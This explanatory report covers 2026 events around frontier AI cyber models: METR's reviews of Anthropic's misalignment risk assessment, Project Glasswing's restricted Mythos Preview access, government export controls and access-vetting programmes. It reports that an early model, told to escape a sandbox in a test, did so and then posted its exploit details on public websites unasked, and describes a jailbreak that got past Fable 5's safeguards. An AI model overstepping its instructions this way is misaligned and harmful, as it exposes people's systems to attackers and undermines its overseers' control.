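Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, posed little risk of catastrophe. METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

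Jurkovic and colleagues had read a private version of the report. It contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way of knowing it. The researchers could warn readers about this, but the examples remained private.

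An earlier review had a similar outcome. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including from METR's own tests.

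Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it. It had no veto in November over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how far AI is speeding up the company's own research and draws on more than eleven weeks inside it. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion.

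The contrast probably reflects what METR had seen more than any change in Anthropic's attitude. A team that sees internal measurements and forecasts has many more secrets it could reveal than a reviewer who reads one document. Deeper access can therefore lead to better-supported conclusions that the public is less able to check.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgement, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might escape human control. An auditor in a mature field can certify that a company has met a known standard, but this field has no such standards yet, and Cotra argues that people cannot develop them without seeing the evidence. Anthropic answers that some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. The concern about malicious actors justifies keeping something like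 a working jailbreak secret. It has less to do with the November redactions, which Anthropic explained by the risk of speeding up other developers.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about those redactions on 27 November. Anthropic's head for the United Kingdom and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

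## April to June 2026: Anthropic shares Claude Mythos Preview with chosen defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not release the model to the public. Instead it gave access to 11 large organisations and more than 40 others through Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted most of these partners to run the model on their own software and fix the flaws it found before attackers had anything similar. Testers such as METR, by contrast, study a model to judge how dangerous it is.

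### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. They found that, with little human help, it could discover unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and write exploits (working attacks) for them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, describes a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a program that many products use to process video, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The developers fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

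Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, so they are hard to separate from useful work. A request to look for flaws in a program also reads much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or an attacker. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

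Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026), an account of the model's abilities and risks, that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. The policy covers dangers such as biological weapons and the automation of AI research, and Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks of those kinds remained low. It chose to withhold the model anyway, and could reverse that decision whenever it considered its safeguards ready.

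Early versions had also behaved recklessly in tests, and a model that oversteps its instructions can do damage even if the partner using it follows every rule. In one test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic had shared early versions with some outside pilot users, though it saw no severe incident of this kind with the final version.

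### How far ahead the model was

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in April and described two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the other, it attacks a whole simulated network. AISI's main network, The Last Ones, imitates a company's computers. Taking control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which performed better, and reported those results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

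| Test | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert-level exercises | 73% success | No model could do any before April 2025 |
| The Last Ones, first checkpoint | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 steps on average |
| The Last Ones, newer checkpoint | Finished 6 of 10 attempts | OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network | First checkpoint: none; newer one: 3 of 10 | No other model had finished it |
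| CyberGym, a public test of reproducing known flaws | 83% | Claude Opus 4.6: 67% |

Ten attempts at The Last Ones are too few to rank two models. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as 6 to 3 more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower adds to the evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead.

Both simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. No staff were defending them, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. It also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself, but could not say how it would perform against strong defences.

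The evidence from the American government is thinner. Finley (2026), in the Associated Press report *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, describes tests that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran through Project Glasswing. An unnamed official said that the model had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had said at a hearing on 11 June that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems", attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment. The official's more cautious account seems safer to rely on. Neither account compares Mythos with another model or a human team, so both are weak evidence of how much it added.

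*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the AI research group Epoch AI, treats writing exploits and finding flaws as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models about equal, partly because several early comparisons used a weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview than the one partners received.

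The model's improvement at finding flaws is harder to measure, because the available tests had become too easy for the best models. Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded publicly. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search. If a company finds 20 flaws by spending $10,000 on an older model, then 150 by spending $100,000 on a new one, it has found many more flaws but fewer per dollar. The older model might have done as well with the larger budget.

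Cloudflare, a partner that runs network and security services for websites, came closest to a fair comparison by putting other leading models through the same set-up. Those models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but usually stopped after describing a bug, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor ones into a serious exploit. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

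Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was uncertain. Defenders benefit from exploits because a working one proves that a flaw is real and shows how urgent the repair is. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Attackers benefit more directly from exploits because they need them to carry out attacks. The review therefore supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public more strongly than it supports the claim that defenders needed this model to find flaws.

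### Partners, prices and terms

Three of the launch partners, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft, run large cloud platforms. The others were Apple, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Linux operating system. The 40-odd other organisations also build or maintain critical software. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement.

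Anthropic offered the participants a total of up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A token is a short piece of text, often a single word. Split equally among 50 organisations, the credits would be worth $2 million each, enough for 80 billion tokens of input. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Two security projects received $2.5 million of this through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received the other $1.5 million.

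Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and none received the weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that AWS admitted only organisations on an approved list, which it would contact itself. Open-source maintainers could apply to Anthropic through a separate programme.

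Anthropic restricted partners to cybersecurity work. They could search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, protect individual devices, and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic also intended them to scan open-source software. It asked partners to share lessons with one another as far as they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

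Anthropic monitored use with small programs that read the values the model computes while it works. These were built to detect three kinds of activity: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing self-spreading malicious programs; risky work that defenders sometimes need to do, such as writing exploits; and routine work, such as searching for flaws. Anthropic recorded these signals for partners but did not block the model's answers, so that trusted defenders could work freely. It planned to block the first kind of activity and most of the second in a public model.

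This arrangement depends heavily on choosing partners well. Someone at a partner organisation who wanted a working exploit could get one before Anthropic noticed the request, though Anthropic could end the partner's access afterwards. OpenAI had faced a similar problem with GPT-3, when researchers studying propaganda made requests that looked much like a propagandist's.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 additional partners, bringing the total to roughly 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says Anthropic chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and computer hardware, which the first group had mostly lacked. Each had to meet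 Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

### What partners had found by late May

In its May update, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. One bank used the model to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

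Anthropic gave few details of the 10,000 flaws because publishing them before users had installed fixes would have helped attackers. This is a good reason, but without the details, outsiders could not check the total or see how many of the flaws mattered in practice.

The results from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, are easier to assess because they concern finished repairs. Earlier in the year, Mozilla searched Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla as saying that it then tried an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in version 150. A zero-day is a flaw that a program's makers do not yet know about. Anyone who updated Firefox got these repairs, even if they had no access to the model.

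The Firefox team had been working "around the clock" since February, so the second search may have involved more effort and a better method. Mozilla's figures therefore do not show that the model was twelve times as good as Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. The model contributed speed, since no human team would have found 271 in that time.

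### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 repairs

Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It published figures for each stage of checking and repair, which show how many reported flaws were real much more clearly than the partners' total does.

The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. By late May, six independent security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had carefully assessed 1,752 of the vulnerabilities rated high or critical.

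| Stage | Number | Share of the 1,752 assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | – |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

About one in ten of the assessed reports was a false alarm. Another 493 described real flaws that the model had rated as more severe than they were. The model was much better at recognising flaws than at rating their severity, and anyone who relied on its ratings would have overstated the number of serious flaws by about 60%.

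Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 reports and estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the same rate holds for the 4,450 unassessed reports. If the reviewers began with the most convincing or most alarming reports, the rate for the rest would be lower.

Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that they had repaired 75, or 14%. Not all of these were among the 1,094 confirmed flaws, because some maintainers had asked for reports without waiting for an assessment. Anthropic had sent them 1,129 unchecked reports, of which the model had rated 175 as high or critical. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

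The count of repairs was low partly because many maintainers were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic gives them before publishing a flaw. Some had probably made repairs without announcing them, which Anthropic could detect only by scanning the code again. But Anthropic also acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

For each report, someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, check whether a fix already exists, and write an explanation for the maintainer. The maintainer then has to design a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else. Mythos Preview made the initial search for flaws much faster but did not speed up these later steps as much.

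Many partners also used Mythos Preview to write patches. However, Cloudflare found that when an AI coding assistant wrote patches for its bugs, some fixed the original problem but quietly broke something else. Companies therefore still have to test each patch thoroughly before sending it to customers.

Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to repair. A small team that could work on only one at a time would repair about six in 90 days. If it received 20 reports on the same day, it would miss the 90-day deadline for most of them, and under its normal policy Anthropic would then publish flaws that attackers could still use.

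Slower reporting gives such a team time, but the flaws remain. Another model may find them before Anthropic reports them, and maintainers cannot prioritise a flaw they have not heard about. Reporting the most dangerous flaws first and paying people to work on repairs would probably help more. Anthropic moved in this direction by supporting a project that helps maintainers sort bug reports, and in June it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them.

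Companies can repair vulnerabilities faster when they own the code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference from the open-source figures mainly to these companies fixing their own software without having to go through volunteers. It also suggests that, for much of this work, the number of people available to make repairs mattered more than access to the strongest model. The comparison is rough because the 2,100 include flaws of unstated severity.

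Anthropic also advised companies to test and install updates faster and to use defences that do not depend on any particular fix, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

### Repairing products instead of publishing research

OpenAI's GPT-2 partners were academics, who could study misuse but had no direct way to put defences in place. Most Glasswing partners look for flaws in products they control, so they can fix those flaws without persuading anyone else. This makes it much more plausible that their access protects people who never use the model, as the Firefox repairs did.

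Outsiders learn less from partners like these than they did from Cornell's researchers, who published their survey data. A company has good reason not to publish a list of its vulnerabilities, even repaired ones, since the list might alarm customers. Cloudflare and Mozilla nevertheless published accounts that included details unflattering to Anthropic, such as the number of bugs that other models could also find. Most of what the public knows about the other partners' work comes from totals and examples that Anthropic selected.

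OpenAI had planned to take its partners' results into account in its decisions about release, whereas Anthropic made the release of a model as capable as Mythos Preview depend on better safeguards, which it was developing itself. Anthropic would therefore not necessarily delay a release to give a slow partner more time to repair its software.

### Objections to the choice of partners

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". That fairly describes the launch partners but overlooks the 40-odd other organisations. The case for starting with such companies is that one repair to a widely used product protects all its users, while a hospital given the model would protect only itself.

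However, many attacks do not depend on flaws that a software maker can repair. Anthropic's system card reports that an outside tester's simulated networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which are common in real organisations. Mythos Preview took over one of these networks from start to finish. A repair from Microsoft does not help a school that never installs it, or one that reuses passwords. Choosing partners by how many people depend on their code therefore leaves out many of the organisations most exposed to these attacks.

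The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American government's civilian cyberdefence agency, also had to wait. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency got full access only in about the second week of June, two months after the launch, and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. The delay may therefore have had as much to do with the government as with Anthropic.

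Anthropic agreed that its scheme was too small. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It planned to add more partners and expand its verification programme. It said it could not safely offer the model to everyone without much stronger safeguards. Meanwhile, it offered security teams at qualifying customers the tools its partners had built, to use with public models. If other models can find many of the same flaws, as Cloudflare's experience suggests, this may have helped organisations outside the scheme considerably.

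### Publicity and commercial interest

The announcement revived the suspicion that OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal improvement. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who objected that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The sceptic also wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the vulnerabilities and how much people had helped.

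AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs partly answered this objection, since neither relied on Anthropic's word alone. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes of its reports on many vulnerabilities that it could not yet describe. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it does not reveal the text. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check that it matches the hash. A match proves that the company had written the report by April, but not that the flaw was important or that the model found it unaided.

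Specialists continued to disagree about how exceptional the model was. In June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives signed a letter opposing government restrictions on newer Anthropic models. According to Finley, they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". This argument served the signatories' interest in keeping their access, but Epoch AI also had doubts about the model's advantage in finding flaws.

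Anthropic also stood to gain commercially. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were partners that also offered the model on their cloud platforms, and participants would have to start paying when their credits ran out. A partner that had built its security work around the model might find it inconvenient to stop using it. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it had to pay only for the computing. These incentives are a reason to prefer evidence from organisations that do not sell the model, though they do not show that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

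Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually take over such projects. It gave no date, and in June it was still choosing the partners itself. The company expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

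## June to December 2026: governments and verification programmes decide who gets access

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced about 150 more Glasswing partners, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to choose such partners together with the federal government. Ten days later the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. OpenAI then limited its next model to customers the government had approved. Anthropic also began releasing its strongest models in two versions, one for the public and one for vetted users, and by October individual security researchers could apply for access to the second.

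| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs the order on vetting advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic suspends them for all users |
| 26 June | OpenAI offers GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers; Mythos 5 returns for some American organisations |
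| 30 June | The government lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 August | Officials complete the framework for vetting models but do not publish it |
| 6 October | Anthropic opens three tiers of access to vetted applicants |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause on general release of new frontier models |

### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking skills exceed a threshold in classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to select those partners.

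Under the order, the 30 days come before the partners' access, although O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes them as a period before public release. The government would get access first, then the partners, then the public. A developer that gives officials the full 30 days must therefore either delay the public release or shorten the partners' head start by a month.

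The order does not authorise compulsory licences, so a developer could in principle decline to take part. An earlier draft, which Politico published on 22 May, proposed a 90-day window. The news site PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing that version after objections from industry, including the investor David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI.

Two other provisions of the order addressed problems Glasswing had run into. Officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and similar organisations get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of Glasswing's first partners had been organisations of this kind. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for vulnerabilities, check the results and decide which repairs should come first. This could spare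 maintainers from receiving reports of the same flaw from several companies at once. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks after the order's deadline.

### Anthropic's new models go offline

In May, Anthropic wrote that nobody had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding that model, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and it went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards.

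Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote to Anthropic's Dario Amodei to put both models under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons, including those living in the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

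The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing the release found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. If so, any Fable 5 subscriber could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

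Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on less capable models. Several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration.

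Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and an executive at an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, and told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives had made a similar argument in their June letter.

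Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not already get. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have achieved by developing the technique further. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the government seems to have believed otherwise. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because Amazon would not share details of its discussions with officials, and Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

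Amazon is a Glasswing partner, Anthropic's main cloud backer and a seller of Anthropic's models, so it had reasons not to report anything that might take Fable 5 off the market. This makes its report more credible. But other partners may now hesitate to report a minor flaw in a model's safeguards if they think the government could respond by shutting the model down.

### How access returned

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says it stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may be too vague to help an attacker, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. The new classifier interrupts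 harmless coding and debugging work more often.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which the company described as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. O'Brien quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic's work had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, did not return until 1 July. That order would make sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than a filter.

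The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also agreed to lend staff and computing power to government testers, notify officials of serious jailbreaks and take part in the clearinghouse. These commitments cover much of what the order had left optional for every developer. Anthropic also asked for regulation that would bind its competitors equally.

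The dispute had shown that companies and governments had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what users can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker public models could do the same things. A scale alone would not have ended the dispute, because someone has to assign the scores and the two sides disagreed about what the technique could do.

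### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only roughly 20 government-approved customers could use it, and OpenAI did not name them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick about the release two days earlier.

OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it stayed below the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged that combining the model with other tools might create risks it had not foreseen. OpenAI objected more to the procedure than to the caution, saying that this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default". It said it expected wider availability within weeks.

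Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were deciding company by company who got the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The timing supports her criticism, since the order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, but they were already approving customers in June, before they had finished the rules. OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen the government use compulsory powers against Anthropic, which probably made refusing look risky.

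### The trusted-partner list

In July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was now deciding which companies and other organisations got the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the recipients themselves, often including large business customers. CNBC cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House official responded that the government does not approve AI releases by private companies.

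Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can let the developer choose the release date and still decide who gets the model first. OpenAI had said in June that officials approved Sol's first customers, which supports CNBC's account at least for that model.

Officials completed the framework by their deadline and discussed it with leading technology companies at the White House on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt cheaper models that developers publish for others to run. The White House did not release the text. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked for its release in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

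Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework only to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers. The signatories argued that this favours the biggest laboratories. A large developer can plan its next release around rules it has read, while a small one may not know whether the exemption covers its model. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the text was still unpublished on 10 September.

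Companies that wanted early access had a similar problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says membership of the "trusted partner" programme may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, and reports confusion outside the administration about how the programme works. The arguments for keeping the tests classified do not apply to the criteria for partners. A developer that had seen the tests could train a model to do badly on them, and the questions might help attackers. Publishing the security controls that partners need would reveal very little to an attacker, and would let a hospital group, for example, install them.

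By early December, the clearest public sign of how the US government selects users came from Anthropic, which reviews every application for its highest tier of access with the government. Anthropic lists the evidence applicants must supply, but does not explain how officials judge it, and sets no target time for decisions. It has said it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

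### One model in two versions

In April Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview entirely from everyone outside Glasswing, but with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 it withheld only some of a model's abilities. The public can use Fable 5 for programming, writing or research, but classifiers check each exchange for hacking. When they detect a risky request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older, less capable model, initially Opus 4.8. Vetted users of Mythos 5 encounter fewer of these blocks.

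Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as searching for vulnerabilities. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that unlocks only requests in this margin gives an attacker little of value. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin wider than in any earlier launch, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate users. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique unlocked only requests in this margin.

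A company can adjust its safeguards after release so that they affect fewer harmless requests. On 7 August Anthropic updated Fable 5's separate biology safeguards, which had been switching people to a weaker model when they wanted to understand their symptoms or laboratory results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

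On 1 September, Anthropic again released two versions of a model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Public access to this class of model has also become cheaper. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the latest public version costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners paid for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out.

### Anthropic's three tiers

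Security professionals whose work the classifiers block can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. In July the program was free, covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models, and had one level of access. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, add the Mythos models and divide users into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
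| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Mock attacks with permission, exploit development | Mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| What Anthropic checks | Identity, type of work, login security | Also proof of testing experience, background checks, control of devices | Also authority to test such systems; joint review with the US government |
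| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, now often longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, so an independent researcher with a passport, a phone for a live photograph and a paid subscription may be able to use a Mythos model within days. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations. Anthropic recorded those partners' requests but did not block them, while the researcher gets less freedom. Defense Access loosens the cybersecurity safeguards without removing them, and Anthropic warns that they will sometimes block permitted work even for approved users.

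The Red Team tier is for organisations that imitate attackers to test defences. A testing firm can qualify with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and provide a redacted report, contract or client reference. An in-house team must show that its company runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

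Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. But organisations only have to attest that they have the required security controls, which a careless or dishonest applicant could do falsely. Some requirements limit the damage that stolen credentials can do. For example, organisations with Defense Access use API keys, which are codes that let their software use the model. They must replace these keys at least every seven days, so a thief could use a stolen one for a week at most. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys in this tier and require logins that resist phishing.

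No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a website with traffic), extortion, physical damage or interference with elections. Approval normally covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent research that follows the programme's rules. A security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. Its staff may use the model and deliver finished reports, and it may sell defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt themselves. Such products would in effect let a firm pass its access to people Anthropic has not vetted.

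### What Anthropic records and whom it refuses

Members of the programme must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Automated monitors flag suspicious activity and, by default, people review the flags. This gives Anthropic a chance to catch an approved user who turns to crime, but the stored data may include descriptions of unfixed flaws. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

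Under its October rules, Anthropic decides whether to refuse an applicant by considering the work the organisation does, whether it can confirm who the organisation is, and whether somebody could divert the model or force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant may try again after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

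These published criteria are a clear improvement on GPT-3's waiting list, which people with the right contacts could skip. But they do not remove the conflict of interest that the Stanford report identified in 2021, because Anthropic still decides whether a critic of its models keeps access to them.

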